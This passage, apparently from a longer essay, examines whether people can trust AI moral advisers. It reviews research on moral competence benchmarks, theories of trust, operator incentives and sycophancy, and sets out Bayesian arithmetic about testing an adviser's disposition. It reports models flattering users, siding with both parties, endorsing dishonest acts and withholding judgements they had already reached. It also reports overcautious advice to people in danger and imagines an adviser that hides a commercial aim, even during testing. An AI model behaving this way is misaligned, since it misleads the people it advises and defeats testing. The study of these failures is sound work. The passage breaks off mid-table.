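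Some arithmetic shows when agreement is a good test of an adviser. Suppose that you and the adviser answer the same yes-or-no questions, and that your errors are independent. If you are right with probability p and the adviser is right with probability q, you agree whenever you are both right or both wrong, so the probability of agreement is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1).

This rises with q only if p is greater than one half. The table shows how often two advisers would agree with you in 100 questions.

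| Your own record | Agreement with an adviser who gets 90 right | Agreement with an adviser who gets 60 right |
|---|---|---|
| 70 right | 66 | 54 |
| 50 right | 50 | 50 |
| 40 right | 42 | 48 |

If you judge two advisers by how often they agree with you, you will prefer the better one only if you are right more often than not. If you are usually wrong, you will prefer the worse one, and nothing in your experience will show you the mistake.

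Even if you have good judgement, you can go wrong by testing an adviser on how often it agrees with you, because its errors may not be independent of yours. Suppose you get 70 questions out of 100 right, and a third adviser has learned your outlook so well that it agrees with you on 95. It can get at most 75 right, and only if you are wrong on all five questions where it disagrees. Yet it does better on this test than the adviser who gets 90 right and agrees with you on 66. An AI system that adapts to its user could easily be like the third adviser.

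Nguyen calls the result a runaway echo chamber, because each choice of adviser can make the next choice worse. The experiments by Lyu and colleagues suggest how this could happen with AI. Two weeks after talking to an adviser, their participants leaned further towards its moral outlook, and they would presumably have judged the next adviser by that altered outlook. This can happen even if nobody is lazy or dishonest. Partisan media can also trap their audiences, but many of their claims concern matters such as the climate, where people have other ways to find out that they have been misled.

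One suggested remedy is to stop selecting advisers and let everybody influence you. Nguyen reports that when Bert Baumgaertner tried this in computer models, it helped only if people's confidence was assumed to match how often they were right. Otherwise, it spread the most entrenched beliefs. Nguyen finds no simple cure, but Ruth can partly address the problem by including some advisers she would not have chosen for agreeing with her. When they disagree with her, she can re-examine the question before counting the disagreement against them.

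McGrath asks for a check that people on different sides of a moral dispute could all accept, whereas Cholbi asks only how one person could find an expert for herself. Nguyen thinks individuals can often do what Cholbi says they can't, but that nobody can meet McGrath's demand on a cognitive island. People with different moral outlooks will pick different experts, or rank the same experts differently. Ruth may therefore have good private grounds for trusting an adviser. The committee members may have such grounds too if they share an outlook, but they can't expect a family with a different outlook to accept those grounds as a credential.

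### Seeming to be an expert

Developers and researchers can test a model on thousands of cases, which nobody can do with a neighbour, but the results depend on what they count as doing well. In one kind of study, people read moral judgements or advice without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them, and either guess which is which or say which is better. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found seven that used a version of this method. In one of the seven, published in 2025, Dillion and colleagues found that a language model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. Snoswell and colleagues welcome comparisons of quality as more informative than asking people to guess which author is human.

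The result shows only what readers perceived. If readers who are not moral experts can't reliably identify one, their ratings are unreliable too. Readers may also be responding to fluency, warmth or length, all of which developers can train into a model without improving its judgement. The finding is evidence against the idea that people would immediately notice how much worse a machine's moral advice is, but it gives Ruth no reason to think the advice is right.

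In a February 2026 Nature paper, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities set out what better evidence would look like. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), that "You can perform well but not understand". Even if Ruth only wants the right answer, it matters how the adviser reaches it, because no one can test every case in advance, and an adviser that gives the right answers for the right reasons is more likely to keep giving them in untested cases.

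Some writers would not use the word "competence" for AI models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that present models lack competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Haas and colleagues use the word in a weaker sense, which is enough for this condition. Whether anything in a machine could take the place of concern for others is a separate question, about good will.

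Haas and colleagues identify three challenges in measuring competence. One, the facsimile problem, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Models have been trained on the standard moral tests and much commentary on them, so a good score may show only that a model has seen the answers. Haas and colleagues therefore propose adversarial cases, which are designed to expose imitation and which a model is unlikely to have seen. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and an unusual family tree. They also propose giving models the same case in different words and formats, since models have sometimes given opposite answers to a question depending on whether it was multiple choice or open-ended.

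Moral multidimensionality is the problem that many considerations can bear on a moral decision at once, and their relevance depends on context. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party. Whether one lies on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. The proposed test is to change details of a case, some morally relevant and some not, and see whether a model's answers change when, and only when, they should. For the committee, this would mean changing a patient's chance of recovery in one version of the file and her surname in another.

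Moral pluralism is the problem that moral standards vary across cultures and fields of life, so there may be no single standard for testing a system used worldwide. A clever test cannot solve this problem, according to UAB Reporter, and Haas and colleagues suggest an international effort to develop evaluations suited to particular cultures. Such evaluations might show whether an adviser understands what a given community expects of a daughter, but not whether those expectations are right.

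### Testing whether a model notices what matters

Most existing research does not meet these demands. Snoswell and colleagues counted what the 69 papers, published between 2020 and 2025, had examined:

| What the papers examined | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Verdicts on cases | 68 |
| Agreement with a reference answer, such as a crowd's or an expert's | 52 |
| Consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 |
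| Quality of the reasons given | 27 |
| Whether a verdict fell within a reasonable range | 10 |
| Whether the model could tell that it needed more information | 3 |

None of the papers investigated whether the reasons a model gave were the ones that had produced its verdict.

Snoswell and colleagues object to using reference answers because, outside extreme cases, reasonable people disagree about moral questions. A majority vote does not solve the problem, since majorities can be inconsistent. Suppose three committee members are ranking patients A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C; another B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so a model that matched the majority on every pair could not rank the patients from first to last.

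They also complain that nearly all the cases come with the morally important facts already picked out, and they estimate that finding those facts is 99% of the work. When a three-sentence test case says that a man lied to his sister, the model has little left to find. Ruth's account is full of details such as the make of her father's stairlift, and a good adviser has to notice among them that he asked about the care home one evening in spring.

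*Discerning What Matters* compared performance on both kinds of case. In its first experiment, six models and members of the public completed five tasks on 12 published dilemmas: identifying the morally relevant features, weighting them, explaining why each one mattered, reaching a conclusion and naming any further information they would want. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs, without being told who wrote them, and chose the better one on each task. No model did significantly worse than the members of the public on any task, and OpenAI's GPT-4o did better on four of the five.

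For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases without morally loaded words, added irrelevant details, and also recruited professional philosophers to respond. This time, three of the six models did worse than members of the public at identifying what mattered. The estimated win rate of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet against the public's answers on this task fell from about 53% in the first experiment to about 41% in the second. The other three models, including GPT-4o, did not differ significantly from the public. No model was clearly worse at giving reasons or drawing conclusions, so the weakness was mainly in noticing and weighting what mattered.

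The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the models because the researchers used the best of several human responses to each case but the first response from each model. They also tested only 24 cases, and AI companies have since replaced all six models.

The raters did not judge the philosophers' answers better than other people's on any of the tasks. According to the study, this suggests that ordinary people reason about such cases about as well as professionals do. But the raters were ordinary people too, so it might equally be that they couldn't recognise better moral reasoning, as Cholbi would predict. Lay ratings cannot show which explanation is right.

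A study that tested newer models with a different method found a more encouraging result. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) wanted a test that needed neither human raters nor another model as judge. They compare using models to judge other models to having students mark each other's homework. They had AI systems generate 1,000 short cases covering many kinds of moral concern, set among family and friends, at work, in institutions and among outsiders. They then made noisy versions by inserting an emotionally charged but irrelevant story, adding irrelevant details, or placing the case in the middle of an unrelated chat. Eight recent models listed the morally relevant features of the clean and noisy versions, and software measured how similar in meaning the two lists were.

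Distractions often changed how many moral features a model listed, but for all eight models the content of the lists stayed above the researchers' threshold for similarity. Kilov and colleagues conclude that models pick out much the same moral features with or without distractions, contrary to earlier studies. One of those studies found that distractions changed models' verdicts. Both findings could be true, because a model might notice the same features each time but weigh them differently.

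The method would also pass a model that always overlooked the same important fact, because its lists would still be very similar. Kilov and colleagues know this, and rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on clean cases. The test therefore still depends on human judgement, although researchers no longer need to collect it for every new case. The result gives Ruth some reassurance that irrelevant details in a long account need not stop a current model from finding the relevant ones, but it doesn't show that the model will notice when a relevant fact is missing.

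### Grading the reasons

Examiners who disagree about a question can still agree that one student's essay on it is better than another's. *MoReBench* (2025) applies this idea to language models. Fifty-three people trained in moral philosophy wrote lists of criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas, with at least 20 criteria for each and 23,018 in all. The criteria cover whether the reasoning identifies particular considerations, explains how they bear on each other, gives usable guidance and avoids recommending something harmful. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically damaging). A second expert reviewed every list.

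A language model then checks which criteria a piece of reasoning meets. This is easier than judging moral quality, because the experts have already decided what to look for. The checker still makes mistakes, and it scored about 76 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement with human graders. The benchmark grades both a model's final answer and the reasoning that precedes it, though the leading commercial models usually provide only a summary of that reasoning.

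Its designers also tested the lists. They asked experts to write weak, middling and strong reasoning about 30 of the dilemmas, and the scores distinguished the three levels. Other experts wrote strong reasoning for the opposite conclusions. The two sets of strong answers averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference small enough to be chance, so the benchmark does not appear to favour either conclusion. These specialists missed many of the criteria in answers of about 500 words, so a score well below 1 need not mean poor reasoning.

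The models tested included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the strongest available in 2025. Neither a model's size nor its scores in mathematics, coding and science predicted how well it reasoned about moral dilemmas. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a summary of research in the field, models met 77.5% of the criteria on avoiding harm but only 41.5% of those on logically integrating the considerations. If that pattern holds for Ruth's adviser, she can expect it to mention her father's safety and his wish, and to avoid saying anything dreadful, but she should carefully check how it gets from these considerations to its verdict.

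The models also reasoned better within some moral theories, notably Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics of duty, than within others. The designers suspect that common training methods caused this. More than 70% of their own experts came from the United States or the United Kingdom, and a different panel might have given more weight to what grown children owe their parents.

### What tests can show without agreed answers

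Consistency is the easiest part of competence to test. The committee could submit the same five files in a different order and see whether the ranking changes. MINT Lab reports a study of 20 models in which even the best gave the same answer to differently worded versions of a dilemma only 60% to 80% of the time. Those models are now old, but anyone can repeat the test on a newer one in an afternoon.

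Passing a consistency test proves little, however. Another study that MINT Lab describes presented seven models with more than 10,000 personal conflicts from an internet forum. GPT-4 and one of the Claude models were highly consistent with themselves, but agreement between models ranged from weak to worse than chance. When two consistent models contradict each other, at least one is consistently wrong, unless both answers are acceptable.

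Researchers can also test whether an AI adviser responds properly to relevant facts without agreeing on a final answer, provided they agree on the direction in which each fact should count. Suppose a patient's chance of benefiting from the drug falls from 60% to 20% and nothing else changes. Committee members who disagree about how to rank the patients can still agree that she should not move up. Changing her surname should make no difference. These tests assume some moral agreement, because someone has to decide which facts are relevant. That is easy for surnames, but the committee disagrees about whether catching the disease at work should count in the nurse's favour.

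Readers can also assess the quality of an adviser's reasons, as MoReBench shows. They can check whether the adviser left out an important consideration, contradicted itself or drew a conclusion that doesn't follow. Ruth could do some of this herself, and a panel of people who disagree with each other could do it better. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) goes further and proposes testing for the structural conditions of competence before anyone decides which values a system should have.

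Snoswell and colleagues combine several of these tests in their account of a reasonable moral agent. Such an agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes only reasonable mistakes. Clear cases help to set the acceptable range. For example, an adviser that would give the drug to the richest patient fails, and people can recognize this without a theory of justice. People who live together despite deep moral disagreements ask roughly this much of each other, and it would be strange to ask much less of a machine.

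Reasonableness may not be enough to justify deference. Two advisers could pass every test described here and still disagree. Suppose both notice that one patient is a nurse infected at work and explain clearly why that might matter. One puts her first because the hospital owes her something, while the other puts her third because another patient stands to gain more years of life. The committee can't determine from these tests which adviser weighed the considerations correctly. MoReBench gave equally good marks to strong arguments for opposite conclusions, which was a sign of its fairness but also means that a high mark can't show which conclusion is correct.

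The tests are most useful for rejecting advisers. One that contradicts itself, reacts to surnames or reasons badly has lost its claim to deference, and the committee can establish this in a way that all the families could accept. For an adviser that survives, the case is strongest where Ruth's own judgement is likely to fail the same tests, for example if she would decide one way after a good night's sleep and the other way after a bad one. The case is weakest where she is already consistent and well informed and the two of them differ only over how much her father's wish should weigh against his safety. There, she has no evidence from testing that the adviser's weighting is better than her own. (Whether an adviser will behave outside the tests as it did in them is a separate problem, which arises for every result reported here.)

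## Good will and what could stand in for it in an AI system

An adviser could pass every test of competence and still serve somebody else's interests. Suppose a company that sells home care offers families a free AI adviser, and trains it to keep old people at home whenever it can. If a care home would be best, the adviser always talks the family out of it. On every other question, it is right 95% of the time. A less competent adviser without this aim is right 65% of the time on both kinds of question.

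If a care home is the right answer to 20 questions out of 100, the skilled adviser gets 76 right and the clumsy one gets 65. The skilled adviser would keep the better record until care-home cases made up nearly a third of the total, so an adviser can have a good record and still have a bad aim. But of the 20 families who need a care home, the clumsy adviser would advise 13 correctly and the skilled one none. Ruth would learn nothing from the skilled adviser, because it would tell her to leave her father at home whether or not she should.

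### Reliance, trust and betrayal

To rely on someone is to plan on their behaving in a certain way. *Exploitative Epistemic Trust* (Dormandy, 2020) uses an example about cake to show that trust involves more than this. If you know that a friend can't stand lemon drizzle cake, you can rely on her not to steal yours. If it is her favourite, you need to be able to trust her not to. Stealing it would be wrong in either case, but she would betray you only if you had trusted her.

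Annette Baier, whose 1986 article shaped much of the later debate, used the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who are said to have told the time by his daily walk. If Kant had overslept, he would have upset his neighbours' plans but not betrayed his neighbours, because he had never accepted responsibility for their punctuality.

Dormandy also separates betraying someone's trust from disappointing it. A friend who promises to meet you at the airport and gets a flat tyre disappoints you but does not betray you. If she forgets you but happens to be at the airport looking for a lost briefcase, she has arguably betrayed you even though you get your lift. The home-care company could betray Ruth in the same way. Its adviser might be right to tell her to leave her father at home, but the company would have invited her trust without trying to deserve it. An honest adviser that weighed everything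 carefully and got the answer wrong would only disappoint her.

### What each account of trust requires

On Baier's account, you trust people when you make yourself vulnerable to them and count on their good will. Karen Jones, who described Peter and his housemates, defended a related view in 1996. She held that trusting someone means being optimistic about their good will and competence, and expecting that knowing you are counting on them will move them to come through for you. Someone who is indifferent to you does not meet these expectations, even if you come to no harm.

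Nobody has shown that an AI adviser feels anything when Ruth writes that she is counting on it. Her message may still change its answers, and the change can help her or merely soothe her. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) compared how six commercial models responded to people who wanted encouragement for a premature decision. Claude Opus was the only one that became more cautious when the user was distressed. In one example, it declined to say "good choice" and asked whether the user wanted to go somewhere or only to escape. A caring friend might respond the same way, but the response doesn't show that the model cares.

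The political scientist Russell Hardin required less for trust. On his account, I trust you when I think it is in your interest to take my interests seriously, usually because you want our dealings to continue. A shoe shop that depends on regular customers has a reason to sell shoes that last. The adviser has no obvious stake in keeping Ruth as a customer, but its developer does.

However, Hardin's mechanism works well only if the customer can tell when she has been badly served. Ruth would know within a month if her shoes were bad, but she may never know whether she was right about her father. A developer that wants her to come back therefore has an incentive to give her advice that seems good to her, which is not always the advice she needs.

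On Katherine Hawley's 2014 account, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Distrusting them means believing that they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it. Neither attitude makes sense without a commitment, so we don't distrust a neighbour for not cooking us dinner. Hawley's account does not require warmth, since a surgeon who dislikes a patient can still meet every commitment to him. This makes it the easiest of these accounts to apply to an AI adviser, provided that somebody has made a commitment. It is doubtful that a model takes on an obligation by producing the sentence "I will always be honest with you", but more plausible that a company does by publishing it.

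### Whether good will needs a motive

The ethicist Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that people cannot trust AI, because it has no feelings towards them, which Baier's and Jones's accounts require, and nobody can hold it responsible, which accounts based on obligation require. He thought that people can only rely on AI, and that talk of trustworthy AI draws attention away from the people who build and use it. Nguyen has defended a broader notion, on which to trust something is to stop questioning it, as climbers do with their ropes. Ruth could certainly have this attitude towards an adviser, but she also needs to know whether the adviser deserves it.

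Engineers use "alignment" to mean making a system's behaviour fit the intentions or interests of the people it is supposed to serve. A defender of AI advisers could argue that alignment can stand in for good will. Ruth wants the right advice about whether to move her father or leave him at home, even if the developer would earn more from the other answer or she would rather hear it. If training has given the adviser a stable tendency to advise in this way, its lack of feeling for her father does not leave him worse off. We already accept something similar from people. A social worker at the end of a long week may feel nothing for the tenth family on her list and still advise them well.

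The comparison is incomplete, because the social worker presumably has a conscience, and we expect a conscience to guide her in cases that nobody foresaw. With a learned system, the evidence for such a tendency comes mostly from its past answers and from its training, which often rewards the answers that people prefer. An adviser with a tendency to advise well and an adviser with a tendency to please will give the same answer whenever the truth is welcome, and they come apart only when it isn't. (A system might also conceal an aim during testing, which is a harder problem.)

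Ryan may be right about the word "trust", but deference does not depend on the word. A stable tendency to advise in Ruth's interest, with proper concern for her father, would satisfy the condition of good will whatever produced it. If that tendency failed, Ruth could be disappointed in the adviser, but she would still lack someone to resent, and only people could have betrayed her.

Concern only for Ruth would not be enough. An adviser devoted entirely to her might recommend moving her father because it would let her sleep. The condition also includes concern for what is right because advice often affects people who did not ask for it.

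### The developer and the operator

Several parties can shape an answer. The developer trains the model, and an operator, such as the home-care company, may build a product on it and add instructions that the user never sees. Even if the developer means well and has trained the model well, the operator may not mean well.

Some developers publish documents that state how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the company wants Claude to care about users' long-term well-being, to avoid flattery, and to keep people coming back only by being of real use to them, as a caring friend would. It lets operators restrict what Claude does but not turn it against users' basic interests. It also asks Claude to consider people outside the conversation, such as Ruth's father. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, tells its models not to tell users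 just what they want to hear.

On Hawley's account, these documents matter more than any reassurance the model might write, because a company can make a commitment and be blamed for breaking it. But a statement of how a company wants its model to behave is weaker than a promise that it will behave that way. Similarly, if a hospital says it wants kind nurses, patients can fairly complain when it makes no effort to find or train them, but one unkind nurse does not show that the hospital was insincere.

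In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had already warned against sycophancy in its Model Spec, and it explained that it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback. Dormandy describes a contractor who sincerely intends to paint a house safely but buys the cheapest paint without checking what is in it, and covers the walls with toxins. She counts this as an unintentional betrayal. A developer that trains a model on users' approval without checking what else that teaches it makes much the same mistake. The quick withdrawal is some evidence that OpenAI took its commitment seriously, but it came only after the public had noticed the problem.

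Dormandy argues that people can also exploit someone by doing exactly what they are trusted to do. In her example, a grown son trusts his parents for financial support. They provide it, but use his guilt about accepting it to make him break off an engagement they dislike. Similarly, a company could give Ruth excellent advice for a year and then triple the price, knowing that she no longer feels able to decide anything without its advice. To judge the company's good will, we therefore have to consider how it uses her dependence as well as how good its advice is.

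### Measuring sycophancy

Researchers have measured sycophancy more thoroughly than any other failure of good will in AI advisers. Early tests checked whether a model would agree with a user who made a factual error, such as saying that Nice was the capital of France. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to personal advice, where there is often no agreed answer. They defined social sycophancy as excessive protection of a person's "face", the self-image they want to maintain in front of others.

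Their benchmark, ELEPHANT, began with 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, each with an answer written by a person. Eight models answered the same requests, and another model, GPT-4o, classified all the answers.

| Behaviour in the answer | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user emotionally | 76% | 22% |
| Uses indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only ways of coping, not ways to change the situation | 53% | 17% |
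| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 90% | 60% |

The researchers also used 4,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had judged the person to be at fault, the models disagreed in 42% of cases on average. In one case, someone had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". They also found that datasets of human preferences used in training rewarded some of these behaviours, so models may flatter people partly because people like it.

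The table is weaker evidence of bad advice than it looks, because a frightened person may need reassurance and the people who answer strangers online are not always tactful. A later version of ELEPHANT added a test whose result is harder to excuse. It presented the same conflict from each side in turn, and in 48% of cases the models told both parties they were not in the wrong.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated this test with 1,000 pairs of accounts, and collected the consumer websites' answers in May 2026. They were concerned that researchers nearly always test models through programming interfaces, which software developers use, while the public uses apps and websites. These are the percentages of conflicts in which each model sided with whoever was telling the story:

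| Model | Consumer website | Programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |

For three of the four models, a member of the public would have encountered roughly twice as much of this behaviour as a researcher using the programming interface. DeepSeek's model showed the reverse. Klem and Peters could not determine which features of the products caused the differences.

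A model can side with both parties even without a tendency to please. Each party describes the conflict in their own favour, and a model that takes each account at face value will tend to side with whoever wrote it. Either tendency biases the advice Ruth gets against her father. She can run the test herself by writing the account he would give and asking, in a new conversation, whether he is right to refuse to move. If the adviser supports her in one conversation and him in the other, neither verdict should count for much.

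Klem and Peters also checked the automated scoring behind the other ELEPHANT measures. Two people and GPT-4o rated the same 100 answers. GPT-4o judged that 53% wrongly accepted the user's framing, but the two people put the figure at 31% and 36%. Cheng and colleagues had found much better agreement in their own check. The both-sides test avoids the problem because the researchers only have to compare the two verdicts.

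### Telling a fault of judgement from a fault of will

A model that doesn't point out a user's wrongdoing may have failed to recognise it, or may have recognised it and not said so. To separate these faults, *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) had seven models first evaluate what a person had done or said, and then reply to that person. In their replies, the models moved towards agreement or avoided taking a position. On the Reddit conflicts, all seven were more likely to drop a judgement that the user was wrong than to adopt one. On a set of unpopular opinions, even the two steadiest models, GPT-4o and one from the Claude family, softened 13% and 18% of their disagreements into partial agreement.

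These models could apparently identify the fault but did not point it out to the person at fault. They would do better on a competence test with cases about third parties than when advising the people concerned. To find out how the adviser judges her plan, Ruth could describe it as a friend's.

More recent models still have the problem. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in extended conversations. In 390 scenarios a good adviser would resist the user, and the models failed to do so between 26% (Grok 4.6) and 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the time. In another 110 scenarios the user deserved support. Adding an instruction to put accuracy first cut Gemini's failures to resist from 64% to 7% and Astra's from 27% to 3%, but it also made all eight models more likely to withhold deserved support. Gemini's rate of withholding it rose from about 5% to 42%, and Astra's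 from 1% to 16%.

An instruction can therefore make an adviser less flattering without making it kinder or wiser. Good will requires distinguishing a user who is making excuses from one who did nothing wrong and can't stop blaming herself. Ruth might be either. A company that advertised only its adviser's low rate of sycophancy would leave out half of what she needs to know.

She should not choose an adviser from a ranking either. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic of ten models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most. But Klem and Peters found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 sided with both parties more often than Gemini 3 Flash did. The two studies tested different Gemini models, but they also measured different things, and a model that avoids gushing may still take the user's side.

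An adviser can also fail a person by being too cautious. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, compared four low-cost models with the most popular human replies to 11,565 posts on a Reddit forum about relationships. The models recognised many of the same problems and used words such as "gaslighting" about as often. But on 153 posts where at least 70% of the comments urged the person to leave, often because of abuse or danger, the models recommended leaving about half as often as people did. The models tended to say that the user deserved respect, or to suggest more communication.

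The forum's voters reward blunt advice, and van Nuenen does not treat their verdicts as correct. Leaving may also be harder than the voters imagine for someone with no money of her own. Still, advice that never tells a frightened person to leave may protect the developer from blame better than it protects her. Van Nuenen suggests safety training as one of several possible causes of this pattern.

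### What flattery does to the person advised

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how flattering advice affects its recipients. They first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

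They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be wrong in a conflict, and read a reply that either sided with them or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who got the flattering version rated themselves as more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined conflicts and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or put things right, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. One experiment varied whether the reply was labelled as written by a person or an AI, and the label made no significant difference.

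The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of flattery. In the live experiment, the researchers instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people less sure of themselves. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was in the wrong, so greater confidence was not always a mistake. The experiments still show that a chatbot's stance can strongly influence people in either direction.

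Participants placed more moral trust in the flattering model. They scored it on a questionnaire that covered, among other things, truthfulness, integrity and good will, and their scores were 6% higher in the first imagined-conflict experiment and 9% higher in the live one. They also said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Ruth's impression that the adviser is on her side is therefore poor evidence that it is. The results also show the weakness in applying Hardin's account to an AI adviser, since a developer who wanted to keep customers stood to gain from the advice that served them worse.

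*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) is less alarming. It found no significant rise in sycophancy since 2024, though every model tested gave more considerations for the participant's view than against it. Chatbots that the researchers had made unusually sycophantic did not push people's choices further apart. Flattery may do more to make people feel right about a past quarrel than to change what they choose, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure. Ruth is exposed to both effects because she has a decision to make and will want to feel justified afterwards.

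### What people look for in an adviser

The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* (2025) describes four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants. Simon Myers and Jim Everett found that people trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones even when both gave the same advice, so people do not simply prefer whatever flatters them. Participants who agreed with an AI adviser's decision still expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human adviser.

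Participants also placed less trust in advisers of either kind who gave utilitarian advice, which aims at the greatest total well-being, such as advice to harm some people for the greater good or to put a larger number of strangers ahead of those close to home. They expected AI to favour such advice. Good will may partly explain their reaction, because someone who consults an adviser usually hopes it will give her and her family special weight, and a strict utilitarian gives them none. A patient's family might reasonably want impartiality from the hospital committee, which ought not to favour anybody's relatives.

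This distrust offers limited protection, because in experiments by Landes and colleagues, attaching a philosopher's name to the same advice did not make it more persuasive. People who doubt AI in general may still be persuaded by a sensible-looking answer to their own question.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked whether people want an adviser that shares their verdict, their reasons or both. They gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with three AI advisers' replies to each. One dilemma was whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare for a presentation at work. For a participant who valued caring for others above achievement, the first adviser recommended the party because being there would show care. The second also recommended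 the party, but because it would help the participant's reputation. The third recommended staying at home, on the grounds that caring for a friend over the years means not exhausting oneself.

| The adviser matched the participant's | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Verdict and reasons | 31% |
| Verdict only | 29% |
| Reasons only | 40% |

Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative grounded in what they already care about. That would be encouraging, because it is close to what a good friend offers. But the result could also arise because two of the three advisers always recommended the same option, so participants who wanted that option had to divide their choices between them. If participants had ignored the reasons and wanted the other option 40% of the time, these two advisers would each have received about 30% of the choices, and the third about 40%. The two advisers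 also did about equally well despite giving different reasons, which suggests that the reasons mattered little. The "participant's verdict" was inferred from the questionnaire, and nobody asked participants what they would have done.

The result was clearer when Park and colleagues let people refuse all three advisers for a set of new tasks. Participants turned down every adviser in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% about whom to let draft a message, and 38% about whom to let act for them. The consulting and acting questions used the same six tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job candidates, so the tasks don't explain the difference between 12% and 38%. The drafting questions used other situations. Refusing to let any adviser draft was most common among people with the strongest value priorities, at 41% of choices, compared with 16% among people with the weakest.

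These choices were hypothetical, and participants made them without seeing how the advisers would handle the new tasks. The pattern is still sensible, because people can ignore a bad answer when they only consult an adviser, but if they let it act, they may learn of a mistake from the person who received the message. Even an adviser built to match a participant's verdict and reasons had no clear advantage when participants chose which adviser to let act.

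## Verifying competence and good will in a learned system

Ruth cannot observe an adviser's competence or good will, so she has to infer how it will behave in her case from its answers and its results in other people's tests. A short calculation shows how much a good test result should raise her confidence in the adviser. The same calculation lets her compare the other kinds of evidence that developers and researchers can offer.

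### How much a passed test is worth

The figures in this calculation are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose that you judge questions like Ruth's rightly with probability 0.7. A well-disposed adviser judges them rightly with probability 0.9. An ill-disposed one does so with probability 0.2, because it steers people towards answers that serve some other aim. If g is the probability that your adviser is well disposed, then by deferring you will be right with probability

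0.9g + 0.2(1 − g) = 0.2 + 0.7g.

Deferring gives you a better chance of being right than the 0.7 you have on your own only if g is more than 5/7, or about 0.714. If g starts at 0.6, deferring would make you right 62% of the time, so you would do better to decide for yourself.

Now suppose that somebody tests the adviser. Well-disposed systems pass each test with probability 0.95, since they make honest mistakes, and ill-disposed systems pass with probability 0.90. By Bayes' rule, each pass changes the odds that the adviser is well disposed as follows:

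new odds = old odds × (chance that a well-disposed system passes ÷ chance that an ill-disposed system passes).

The odds start at 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and have to exceed 2.5. Each pass multiplies them by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.056.

| Straight passes | Probability that the adviser is well disposed | Probability of being right if you defer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.620 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.664 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.704 |
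| 20 | 0.82 | 0.771 |

Ten straight passes are just enough. Ill-disposed systems fail twice as often as well-disposed ones, so a single failure halves the odds that the system is well disposed and cancels the evidence from nearly thirteen passes.

If well-disposed and ill-disposed systems pass a test equally often, each pass multiplies the odds by 1, and a million passes leave the figure at 0.6. So a test's difficulty matters less than whether an ill-disposed system is less likely to pass it than a well-disposed one. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If any system that passes one of twenty tests will pass them all, twenty passes provide no more evidence than one and raise the figure only to 0.61.

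The same calculation applies to competence, with a competent adviser and an imitator in place of the two dispositions. The facsimile problem is the case where the imitator passes as often as the competent adviser.

So far, every error has counted the same. If an ill-disposed adviser's error instead does k times as much harm as one of yours or a well-disposed adviser's, deferring is better only when 0.1g + 0.8k(1 − g) is less than 0.3, the expected harm of deciding for yourself.

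| Cost of an ill-disposed adviser's error, compared with yours | Threshold for g | Straight passes needed from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.33 | None |
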